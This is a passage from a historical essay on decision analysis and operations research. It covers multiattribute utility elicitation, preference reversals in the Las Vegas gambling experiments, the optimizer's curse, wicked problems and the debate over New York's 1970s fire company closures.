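Mirowski also suggested that the name "artificial intelligence" was usefully vague about whether the aim was to imitate people or to assist them, and that this vagueness came from the situation in OR. But McCarthy introduced the name in 1955, and Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing", according to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. Mirowski also compared search in AI to the decision trees of game theory. This similarity may point to a link with OR, but researchers could have learned game theory outside OR.

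Simon's recollections need some caution too. His 1987 article began as a speech to the two American OR societies in October 1986, as *A bit of History in Simon's Article* (2025) notes. He was asking that audience to work with AI researchers, so he had reason to stress what the fields had in common. Shaw's remark is better evidence because he made it earlier and in a different setting. It also shows that he knew what OR could do with well-specified problems and wanted computers to do something else.

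## 1966 to 2008: what decision analysts learned from measuring utility

Ronald Howard's method for the toymaker began with a table of rewards already filled in. Few real decisions come with such a table, and in the 1960s Howard helped to found a profession whose practitioners question clients until they can supply one. He moved from MIT to Stanford University and, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, created the Decision Analysis Group in 1966 at SRI International, where another team developed A*.

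Howard Raiffa, a mathematician at Harvard, independently chose the same name, decision analysis. He had started in OR in the late 1940s, working on submarine detection for the US Navy. In *Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002), he recalls that OR then became more mathematical and its practitioners lost interest in messy problems. They had no advice on how to obtain judgements from experts or how to organise several conflicting objectives.

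At Harvard Business School, Raiffa worked with Robert Schlaifer, a classical scholar who had taught himself statistics. They and their students collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. When experts gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing an unknown quantity, it did so only about a third of the time. The experts also contradicted themselves, so Raiffa learned to ask each question in two ways and discuss any conflict with the expert.

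Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, reviewing the methods used in its reports. He often found that the analysts had paid too little attention to competing objectives and had therefore optimised the wrong function. Charles Hitch had complained about much the same thing at RAND eleven years earlier. In response, Raiffa and his doctoral student Ralph Keeney developed a theory of utility for several objectives at once, which became known as *multiattribute utility theory*.

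### An elicitation, step by step

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, divides a decision analysis into four steps. The analyst structures the problem, estimates the probabilities of the possible consequences, measures the client's preferences, and compares the options by expected utility. Keeney considers the third step, measuring preferences, the weakest of the four.

She can bake in the evening and drive early on empty roads, or bake at dawn and drive through traffic. She first lists her objectives, prompt delivery and fresh bread. Each objective needs an *attribute*, a scale that measures how well an option achieves it. For promptness she uses the driving time, from 45 to 90 minutes, and for freshness the age of the bread when she sets off, from 1 to 11 hours.

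The analyst next tests whether the attributes can be treated separately. With one-hour-old bread, the baker is indifferent between a certain 75-minute trip and an even chance of 45 or 90 minutes. The analyst repeats the question with 11-hour-old bread. If the baker's answers to this and similar questions stay the same, driving time is *utility independent* of the bread's age. The test would fail if, for example, customers would wait 75 minutes for fresh bread but not for stale bread.

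If each attribute is utility independent of the other, her utility function must have a simple form. Her preferences among gambles on driving time are the same whatever the age of the bread, so her utilities for driving time at two different ages can differ only in their scale and zero point. The same is true with the attributes exchanged. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are her utilities for the separate attributes, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, it follows that

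*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

The last coefficient makes *u* equal 1 when both attributes are at their best.

The analyst then finds the two separate curves, using gambles like those in the proof of the expected utility theorem. For driving time, the baker has already given utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 to 45, 60, 75 and 90 minutes. For the bread's age, she thinks five-hour-old bread is exactly as good as an even chance of getting bread that is 1 or 11 hours old, so five hours has a utility of 0.5.

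To find *k*₁, the analyst offers a certain 45-minute trip with 11-hour-old bread. The alternative is a gamble that gives the best level of both attributes with probability π and the worst level of both otherwise. She is indifferent at π = 0.4, so *k*₁ = 0.4. A similar question about one-hour-old bread on a 90-minute trip gives *k*₂ = 0.4. Her utility function is therefore

*u* = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.4*u*₂ + 0.2*u*₁*u*₂

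The final term is the interaction between the attributes. Prompt delivery alone and freshness alone are each worth 0.4 to her, but together they are worth 1, so she regards them as complements.

For any number of attributes, Keeney gives a *multiplicative* form:

1 + *Ku* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂) … (1 + *Kkₙuₙ*)

To find *K*, the analyst sets every utility to 1. With two weights of 0.4,

1 + *K* = (1 + 0.4*K*)²

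and the non-zero solution is *K* = 1.25. If the weights add up to exactly 1, there is no interaction and the function is *additive*:

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *kₙuₙ*

*K* is positive when the weights add up to less than 1 and negative when they add up to more.

The sign of *K* affects which risks a person should take. Suppose one coin toss gives the baker either the best of both attributes or the worst of both, for an expected utility of 0.5. Another gives her either prompt stale bread or late fresh bread, for an expected utility of 0.4, so she should choose the first. If both weights were 0.7, *K* would be about −0.82 and she should choose the second, because having one good attribute would nearly make up for lacking the other. With an additive function, she would be indifferent between the two tosses.

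With three or more attributes, the analyst also checks *preferential independence*, meaning that the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the rest. Six attributes with five levels each can be combined in 15,625 ways, but if the attributes pass these tests, the analyst only has to ask enough questions to find six curves and six weights.

Each weight depends on the range of outcomes being compared, though it is easy to misread as a measure of importance. If every available route took between 45 and 60 minutes, the baker's weight for driving time would drop from 0.4 to about 0.06 because the best and worst trips would differ by much less. She would still care about delays as much as before. An analyst who asks how important driving time is without stating the range will get a number that cannot serve as a weight.

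Finally, the analyst checks the function against further choices. Baking at midnight would give the baker five-hour-old bread and a 60-minute trip, with a utility of

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

The two extreme plans (prompt but stale, and fresh but late) each score 0.4. If she still prefers one of them, some earlier answer was wrong or something is missing from the list. The analyst can also vary the numbers. With *k*₂ held at 0.4, the midnight plan remains the best of the three until *k*₁ exceeds about 0.85, so a moderate error in *k*₁ would not change the choice.

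In one early application that Keeney describes, researchers measured a utility function for each of 20 US Air Force pilots, based on how safe he judged a landing to be given the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose one situation from each of 40 pairs, and the researchers found that his choices agreed satisfactorily with his utility function. Keeney himself interviewed a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital. She had no scientific training, but the interviews went smoothly, and later cases led him to suspect that willingness to think hard mattered more than a quantitative education. Keeney and Sicherman wrote an interactive computer program with commands for assessing the utility curves, finding the trade-offs and testing how sensitive the result was to them.

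### An airport for Mexico City

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the President on how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville helped the ministry compare strategies that differed in where domestic, international and military aircraft would operate. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) lists six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and travel time to the airport.

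An analyst who minimised cost subject to a limit on noise would have treated all noise below the limit as harmless. A utility function could instead express how much each reduction in noise was worth in extra cost. But the analysts assessed the utility function of Mexico's Director of Airports, so people living under the flight paths counted only as far as he chose to count them. Harsanyi's theorem had also left open how much weight each person should get.

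Sometimes it makes little difference whom the analyst asks. Keeney mentions a study of treatments for cleft lip and palate that used a questionnaire to assess the utilities of 89 clinicians and 30 parents. The study found few differences among the clinicians or between clinicians and parents. An airport is a harder case because it serves some people while exposing others to noise.

The six attributes were also too few for the government's decision about how to proceed. A second model added political effects, prestige, and the flexibility to change the policy later. Keeney writes that the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations, but that its influence on the final decision was unclear.

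A utility function could be useful even when there was no immediate decision to make. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a function with ten attributes for the objectives of Woodward-Clyde Consultants. The firm had several directors' utilities assessed over matters such as retained earnings, salaries and professional skills, to show the directors where they disagreed and help them resolve their differences. Keeney noted that analysts might spend several years of labour on a model and the decision maker perhaps a week weighing the results. For some problems, he thought, a few months of that labour would be better spent on preferences.

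### Answers that change with the question

According to expected utility theory, four methods of measuring a client's utility should all produce the same curve. In the *certainty equivalence* method, the client names a sure amount that is as good as a given gamble. In the *probability equivalence* method, the analyst fixes the sure amount and the client names the probability that makes the gamble equally good. In the other two methods, which are less common, the client names either the gamble's better outcome or its worse one.

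Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, found that they did not. The three researchers re-examined utility curves from five earlier studies. Other researchers had divided these curves into the parts above and below a target, such as a given return on investment. A concave curve means a person avoids risk, and a convex curve means the person seeks it.

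| Method | Convex below the target | Concave above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 16 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Probability equivalence | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Analysts using the first method would usually have concluded that people seek risk when they are doing badly and avoid it when they are doing well, while those using the second would usually have concluded the opposite.

The mismatch can reverse an analyst's advice. For example, a man might face a 40 per cent chance of losing $100 and be able to insure against it for $40. If losing $100 has a utility of 0 and losing nothing has a utility of 1, going without insurance has an expected utility of 0.6. Asked what certain loss is as bad as an even chance of losing $100, he says $40. That gives the $40 loss a utility of 0.5, so the analyst would advise against insurance. Asked instead for a probability, he says that losing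 $40 is as bad as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 30 per cent chance of losing $100. That gives the same loss a utility of 0.7, so the analyst would advise him to buy insurance.

The comparison has a weakness, because the five studies questioned different people. The final version of the paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, reports experiments that support the effect and four others. Answers also depended on the probabilities and amounts in the gambles, whether the analyst mixed gains with losses, whether the client was taking on a risk or passing it to someone else, and the wording. In the later *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, the same people answered both kinds of question. *Bias in Utility Assessments* found that the bias varied with the gamble, even in direction, and that showing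 people a starting number could change both its direction and its size. An analyst therefore cannot remove the bias by adding a standard correction.

Some measurements were steadier. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* asked people about air pollution policies that differed in consumer costs, illness and deaths. Their direct judgements of these outcomes were reliable and stable over two weeks. This shows that people can give consistent answers to one kind of question, but not that those answers would match their answers to another kind.

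### The casino in Las Vegas

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more basic inconsistency in people's judgments of which of two bets was better. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Many chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize.

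Students playing for small stakes might not have been trying very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) describes the games, which used a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and a computer. Players used their own money. Forty-four people, seven of them Las Vegas dealers, completed 53 games lasting one to four hours each.

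In one pair, the safer bet gave 10 chances in 12 of winning 9 chips and 2 in 12 of losing 3. The riskier bet gave 3 chances in 12 of winning 91 chips and 9 in 12 of losing 21. Both were worth 7 chips on average. After choosing between such pairs, the players saw each bet again and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The computer then generated a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the dealer bought the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, the player had to play it.

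This procedure rewards honesty, because the stated price affects only whether the sale takes place. Someone who values a bet at 8 chips but asks for 15 will turn down an offer of 12 and keep a bet they value less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed 484 pairs of favourable bets. Players chose the safer bet in 229 of them, but in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they put a higher price on the riskier bet. The opposite reversal occurred in only 10 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the riskier bet. If carelessness alone had caused the reversals, the two rates should have been much closer. With unfavourable bets, the predicted reversal occurred in 76 per cent of the relevant cases and its opposite in about 20 per cent. That result is less secure, since the experimenters excluded 182 of the 530 pairs, mostly because a player had treated one bet as good and the other as bad.

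They suggested that people who have to name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. The prize does not dominate in this way when people choose directly between bets. Nobody played with chips worth more than 25 cents, but one player lost $82.75. People were still inconsistent, even with more money at stake than in a laboratory.

No utility function can fit both sets of answers, since one requires *u*(safer) > *u*(riskier) and the other requires the reverse. Acting on both could also be expensive. If a player values the riskier bet at 15 chips and the safer one at 8, a dealer can sell her the riskier bet for 15, let her exchange it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for 8. She then has no bet and 7 fewer chips.

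### Forgotten objectives

Even a perfect measurement of trade-offs is of limited use if the list of objectives is too short. Raiffa later wrote that he "completely missed the boat" in his 1968 textbook because he was so taken with the mathematics that he said too little about how to specify objectives and generate options.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can list their own objectives. In the first two studies, business students wrote down everything that mattered in choosing where to study for an MBA, a decision they had already made. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these matched something they had written. In the third study, students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through.

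| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives | Already on the student's own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA, first study | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA, second study | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

These are averages per person. In each study, students had left out slightly more than half of the objectives that they later called relevant.

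Participants often missed objectives that they considered important. In the first study, 71 per cent of the students had missed at least one of their five most important objectives. The second study waited a week before asking for rankings so that people would forget which items they had thought of themselves. In that study, 35 per cent had missed their most important objective. In the internship study, students rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 on average and the ones they had missed at 6.8.

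The internship study checked whether students would accept any objective they were shown. When they rated their objectives, the experimenters added an invented one, the chance to mentor other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so students did not treat every suggestion as important. It is harder to rule out that the master list gave some of them objectives they had not held before.

Experienced managers also left out objectives. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. Each spoke for about an hour, answered prompts about customers, shareholders and society, and had a chance to correct the written list afterwards. The combined list contained 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because the executives approved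 the combined list as a group instead of each ticking items on it. But they agreed that it described the company's objectives, and none of them had listed all 39 alone.

Although Bond and colleagues did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions, they warned that a model based on the objectives people report will often leave out something important to them. A week of reflection had not solved the problem, but some kinds of help reduced it. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names. They also did better when they were told that important objectives were missing and challenged to find more.

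Decision analysts therefore had more to offer than Russell's view of OR and related fields suggests. They had a procedure for identifying objectives, and they had experimental evidence about where it failed. But most of the experiments on objectives came more than forty years after Hitch called for better criteria.

### Building a preference

When a person's answers depend on how the question is asked, the analyst has to decide which answer to use. One response to this problem is that people often have no existing utility for an unfamiliar choice and form one while answering. Psychologists call these *constructed preferences*. On this view, eliciting a utility is more like helping someone make up her mind than taking a measurement.

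In keeping with this view, Raiffa told experts to expect contradictions and to treat them as a reason to think harder. An analyst could show a casino player that she had chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other, then ask which answer she would keep. Savage had resolved a contradiction of his own by changing his answer to Allais's second question. When people objected to building a logical structure on such poor data, he replied that it was better to build "on shifting sands than on a void".

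If the interview helps to create the preference, the analyst shares responsibility for it. Another analyst who asks different questions may produce a different utility function that the client would accept just as happily. Both functions may be consistent, so consistency can't show which is better. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking the questions in several formats and checking whether the recommended option stays the same, as the baker's midnight plan did over a wide range of weights. If the recommendation changes, the client has not yet decided what she wants.

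This is awkward for the fixed-objective assumption, which requires an objective that exists and is known before the machine starts. A decision analyst can finish an interview with a formula that meets this requirement. But the formula is based on the answers the client had when she stopped revising them, and the analyst is normally still available if she wants to revise them again.

### Targets and vetoes

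Other analysts tried to ask less of the client. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed *goal programming* at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the 1950s, while Simon was writing about aspiration levels there. The client sets a target for each objective, and the method minimises a weighted sum of the shortfalls:

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *wₙdₙ*

where *dᵢ* is the amount by which a plan misses target *i*, or zero if it meets the target. Unlike a simple test of whether a plan is satisfactory, this still gives an answer when no plan meets every target.

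The baker might want to drive for at most 60 minutes with bread at most three hours old. One plan misses the first target by 15 minutes, and another misses the second by two hours. With weights of 1 per minute and 10 per hour, the weighted shortfalls are 15 and 20, so she should accept the longer drive. With 5 per hour they are 15 and 10, so she should accept the older bread. She therefore still has to make the trade-off when she sets the weights. Some versions avoid weights by ranking the goals strictly, but then the smallest improvement on the first goal outweighs any loss on the second. The basic method also gives no credit for beating a target, so it may select a plan that is worse in every respect than another, as long as both meet all the targets.

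Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, made a more radical change with ELECTRE, a method he published in 1968. In ELECTRE, one option *outranks* another if enough criteria support it and no criterion counts too strongly against it. The weights work like votes, and the client does not have to say how many pesos would make up for a given amount of noise.

In a hypothetical choice between two airport sites, cost, capacity, access and noise each have a weight of 0.25. Site A is better on the first three, which gives it a total weight of 0.75, above the 0.7 needed to outrank site B. But site A would expose 200,000 more people to loud noise than site B, and the client has set a veto at 100,000, so A does not outrank B. Site B has a weight of only 0.25, so it does not outrank A either. The method leaves the two sites incomparable.

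Roy's method abandons the completeness axiom. Savage had guessed that allowing incomparable options would lead nowhere, but here it led at least to a usable procedure. The client learns that the choice between A and B needs more thought, where a utility function would have produced a winner. However, someone still has to choose the weights, the threshold and the veto, and the comparisons can run in a circle, as majority votes can. Wallenius, Dyer, Fishburn and colleagues (2008) describe both multiple criteria decision making, the wider field that includes methods like Roy's, and multiattribute utility theory as still active areas of research and application.

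### The optimiser's curse

A client with the right objective can still expect too much from the option that scores best. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this the *optimizer's curse*. It arises because analysts can only estimate how good each option is, and an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

To see why, suppose ten options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independently of the others. Each estimate is then unbiased, but the option with the highest estimate is overrated unless all ten estimates are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

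The general argument needs only a few steps. Let μᵢ be the true value of option *i* and *V*ᵢ an unbiased estimate of it, so that E[*V*ᵢ] = μᵢ. Let *s* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. By definition *V*ₛ is at least as large as *V*_b, and μ_b is at least as large as μₛ. Taking averages,

E[*V*ₛ] ≥ E[*V*_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μₛ]

so the selected option is, on average, no better than its estimate and usually worse.

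The size of the gap depends on the number of options. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that all ten errors are below *x* is Φ(*x*)¹⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that one of them is. When the ten options are equally good, the average of the largest error is

∫ *x* · 10φ(*x*)Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of *x*. The best-looking option is therefore overrated by about 1.54 standard deviations. For three options the figure is 0.85, as in Smith and Winkler's own illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes. For 30 it is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which draws on the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. This lesson from decision analysis did reach AI students.

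A larger search thus brings more disappointment when the options are similar. The curse is milder when one option is clearly better. With two options and the same errors, the average overestimate falls from 0.56 when they are equally good to 0.21 when one is better by two units. Some of Smith and Winkler's original figures for this effect were wrong because of a simulation error. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures and confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the differences between the true values grow.

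Their remedy was to adjust each estimate using what the analyst knew beforehand. If true values vary around an average *m* with variance τ², and the estimates have an error variance of σ², both following normal distributions, the best guess after seeing an estimate *V* is

*m* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)](*V* − *m*)

This moves every estimate towards the average, and moves unreliable ones further. In the example of ten equally good options, τ is zero, so every adjusted estimate equals *m* and the overestimate of 1.54 disappears. If τ and σ are both 1 and *m* is zero, the highest of ten raw estimates averages about 2.18, but the true value of that option averages about 1.09. The formula halves the raw estimate, so the adjusted estimate also averages about 1.09.

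The correction can also change the choice. Suppose new products usually earn the baker about £5,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £2,000. She estimates that selling wedding cakes would earn £10,000 (standard error £3,000) and selling sandwiches £8,000 (standard error £1,000). The adjusted estimates are about £6,500 for the cakes and £7,400 for the sandwiches, so she should sell sandwiches.

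*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes an article published a year after Smith and Winkler's, with a similar result and Bayesian method. Other researchers had cited the later article only three times in 20 years.

The adjustment works on average only if the analyst has a reasonable idea of *m*, τ and σ, which are further judgements to elicit. It corrects only for errors in estimating the score, not for objectives the score omits. If the baker forgot to list freshness, she could estimate every driving time perfectly and still choose the plan with the stalest bread.

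## 1967 to 1991: disputed goals in planning and measured goals in organisations

A decision analyst can question a client until the answers are consistent, but a city planner choosing a motorway route is working for drivers, shopkeepers and the people whose homes are in the way. Questioning them will not make them all want the same thing. In the 1960s Horst Rittel, who taught design at the University of California, Berkeley, began to call problems like the planner's *wicked*.

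Operations researchers heard about the idea of wicked problems from C. West Churchman, a philosopher at Berkeley who had co-written one of their first textbooks. In *Wicked Problems*, a guest editorial in *Management Science*, Churchman (1967) reported that Rittel used the term for social problems that are badly formulated, with confusing information and many decision makers whose values conflict. The proposed solutions often turn out to be worse than the symptoms.

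Churchman wrote that operations researchers tend to carve off a piece of a wicked problem, solve it, and leave the rest to a manager. He thought this tamed only the problem's growl, so that it "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". Even if an analyst says honestly that a model covers only part of the problem, a large computer program and months of expensive data collection will still give the impression that it covers most of it.

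Churchman therefore proposed the moral principle that anyone who tames part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, does wrong. He knew this would sound ridiculous to people trained to tackle only feasible problems. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly all analysis. He ended by asking the more practical question of how far analysts must go to make a manager understand what their solution leaves out.

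### Problems that nobody can finish defining

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning at Berkeley, expanded the idea into ten properties of wicked problems. The first is that nobody can state such a problem completely before solving it, because each description of the problem already contains a proposed remedy. If poverty means low income, for example, its cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem becomes one of improving schools, and someone then has to say what is wrong with the schools.

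Rittel and Webber applied their argument about wicked problems to optimisation. They called defining the possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of performance "the wicked part of the problem", and thought it probably mattered more than the search for an optimum that follows. In their view, OR methods become usable only after someone has made the most important decisions.

Several of the other properties concern the lack of a test for solutions. Planning problems have no clear end point like a win in chess, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, their effects continue for years, and nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. Planners also cannot list all the possible solutions, or be sure that what worked in one city will work in another. Every wicked problem may also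 be a symptom of a larger one.

Because people can explain the same problem in many ways, evidence seldom settles a dispute about it. Suppose a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers, and then arrests and crimes both rise. Supporters of the hiring can point to the arrests, or say crime would have risen even faster without the new officers. The tenth property is that planners, unlike scientists, have "no right to be wrong", because other people live with their mistakes.

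Even a perfect forecast would not settle whose goals a plan should serve. Rittel and Webber observed that in a diverse society "what satisfies one may be abhorrent to another", and that social scientists had found no welfare function that could resolve such conflicts. Arrow's theorem had already given one reason to expect this. Rittel and Webber argued that handing the decision to experts would not help, because the experts would have to make the same value judgements. They wanted planning to be a process of argument through which participants gradually come to understand both the problem and its solution.

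Their contrast between wicked and "tame" problems is probably too sharp. They counted nearly all public policy issues as wicked, including adjusting a tax rate, but a government can change a tax rate, observe some of the effects and change it back. Argument does not guarantee agreement either, so someone still has to decide when to end it. But their objection to optimisation requires only that the people affected by a policy want different things, not that every policy be irreversible.

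### Ackoff and the wrong problems

Russell Ackoff, who had written the early textbook with Churchman and another colleague, attacked his own profession more broadly. "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried," Ackoff (1979) wrote in *The Future of Operational Research Is Past*. He blamed academic departments and professional societies for preferring respectability to innovation. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003) quotes a passage in which he accepted a share of the responsibility because he had helped to start both.

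Ackoff argued that managers face messes, his term for systems of problems that affect one another and keep changing. An analyst who extracts one problem and optimises it finds the best solution to a model, which is the best solution to the real problem only if the model represents that problem perfectly. Even then, the solution gets worse as conditions change. Ackoff thought an organisation would gain more from becoming better at learning and adapting.

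He also objected to the idea that analysts could be objective by keeping values out of their work. Choosing what to optimise is a value judgement, so he thought objectivity could come only from open discussion among people with different values. He wanted the people affected by a plan to help design the future it was meant to bring about.

Some practitioners tried to do as Ackoff suggested. In *The Practice of OR*, Sims (1981) used his and his colleagues' projects to examine the obstacles to following Ackoff's advice. In *The futures of OR*, Pidd (2001) looked back at Ackoff's prognosis and found that OR had survived, but that in Britain it had changed in some of the ways Ackoff had wanted. Ackoff was not reconciled with the field in 1987, when he wrote, "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me" (quoted in an obituary by INFORMS, 2009).

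OR has survived, contrary to his prediction, but a profession can survive while solving the wrong problems. A better reply would be a case where analysts used a model and a measurable objective to improve a public service. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, offer New York's fire service as such a case, one that Kolesar had worked on himself.

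### Fire engines in New York

Between 1963 and 1968 the number of fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the number of firefighters barely changed. In 1968 the city and the RAND Corporation set up a joint institute, and one of its first projects was for the Fire Department. The institute's analysts rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up the department's punched-card records.

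A fire service exists to prevent deaths and damage, but the analysts judged plans mainly by *response time*, the time a fire company (a crew with its fire engine or ladder truck) takes to reach an alarm. They knew that this was a proxy. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discuss using "internal" measures of performance in place of "global" ones. In a 1975 article quoted by Thomson (2012) in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, the modellers presumed that faster responses save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

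Response time was convenient because the analysts could predict it from very little information. If *n* available companies are spread evenly over an area *A*, each covers an area of *A*/*n*. A square of that size has sides of length √(*A*/*n*), so the average distance to a fire is

*D* = *c*√(*A*/*n*)

where *c* is a constant. Four times as many companies halve the distance. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, supported this rule with theory, simulations and measurements.

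The formula could not show how to divide companies between neighbourhoods. *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* (Walker, 1974) describes a hypothetical city with ten companies and two regions of about the same size, one with many fires and one with few. Placing eight companies in the first region and two in the second minimises the total response time to all fires, but placing five in each makes the average response time the same in both.

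Walker gives no alarm rates, but the square root rule shows what they might be. Suppose the busy region has *f* times as many alarms as the quiet one, and engines always travel at the same speed. The total response time is then proportional to

*f*/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂

Moving a company between regions stops reducing the total response time when *f*/*n*₁^(3/2) = 1/*n*₂^(3/2), so *n*₁/*n*₂ = *f*^(2/3). With eight times as many alarms, the busy region should have four times as many companies, as in Walker's split of eight and two. People in the quiet region then wait twice as long for help as people in the busy one. Splitting the companies equally removes that difference but raises the total response time by about 14 per cent.

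Walker wrote that there was no single correct answer, because the quiet region's residents also pay taxes and expect protection. Kenneth Rider's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1976) let the department produce a range of plans between the two extremes by varying one number. According to its abstract, this avoided "the difficulty of choosing an objective in advance". Officials still had to choose among the plans, but they could see the consequences first. One value produced a plan close to the city's existing allocation.

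### Which companies to close

The same formula could identify where closing a fire company would lengthen journeys least. Suppose two districts are the same size, and one has 16 companies and the other four. Closing one company raises the average distance by about 3 per cent in the first district and 15 per cent in the second. This makes the first district the obvious place to close a company, unless it has more companies because it has more fires.

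According to *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from a 1998 book by two epidemiologists, the analysts sorted areas of the city into seven hazard classes. Areas whose response times were shorter than their class average lost companies. From 1975, a second model simulated removing each company in such an area in turn and selected the one whose removal left the shortest average travel time.

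Thomson explains why this was likely to take fire companies from places that needed them. When the department was growing, it added companies where there were many fires, which shortened response times there. When it had to shrink, those short response times made the same places look as if they had more companies than they needed. Thomson found the same pattern in later cuts. Of 26 closures the city made in 2003 or proposed in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

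*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975) reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. More closures followed during the budget crisis of the mid-1970s. Green and Kolesar count 24 locations closed and ten companies permanently disbanded by 1978. The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. They disagree partly about whether a company that reopened elsewhere under another number had closed.

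Tens of thousands of buildings in New York burned in these years, and the South Bronx suffered especially badly. The Wallaces argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires, which destroyed housing and encouraged landlords to abandon more of it. They also criticise RAND's data, which covered 2,000 journeys by only 15 units, none of them fire engines and 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. RAND stopped timing when a unit reached the alarm box, although getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes.

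The analysts also had doubts. In about 1972 Edward Ignall asked colleagues in a memo what a minute of response time was worth, and proposed comparing distances with recorded damage. The memo is evidence that he wanted to test the proxy and knew how difficult this would be. It is weaker evidence that the team knew its work was unethical, though the Wallaces treat it as proof of this.

Ignall and two colleagues published such a test in 1978, after the main closures. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* used records of 115,000 fires in buildings between 1968 and 1970. In buildings that were not fireproof, the share of fires that were serious when the first company arrived typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile. Response distance, the proxy, therefore rose with severity, but the effect was small. If the average distance in the district with 16 companies is half a mile,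 closing one adds less than a fiftieth of a mile to that average.

This helps the modellers only if a closure could do harm mainly by increasing the distance companies had to travel. The study measured how far the first company had travelled, but a serious fire needs several companies. On a night when 12 of the 16 are already at other fires, a closure leaves three available instead of four. The resource allocation model did subtract busy companies, but the Wallaces complain that it used average conditions, even for peak hours, and never the worst conditions the city might face.

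Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, who knew the fire chief John O'Hagan and defends him, disputes the claim that the closures caused the destruction. In *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, she criticises Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, which blames RAND and O'Hagan. She points out that the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. Fire deaths across the city fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, although the department had lost nearly a fifth of its uniformed staff. Flood writes that one part of the Bronx went from 836 buildings to nine in a decade, but census records show 836 homes there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980.

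Neither side's figures settle the matter. Fires and abandonment were increasing before the first fire companies closed, so the closures cannot have started the crisis, but they may have made it worse. Deaths could have fallen even while a large amount of housing was lost, especially if many people had already moved away. Isolating the effect of the closures would require comparing similar neighbourhoods that did and did not lose companies.

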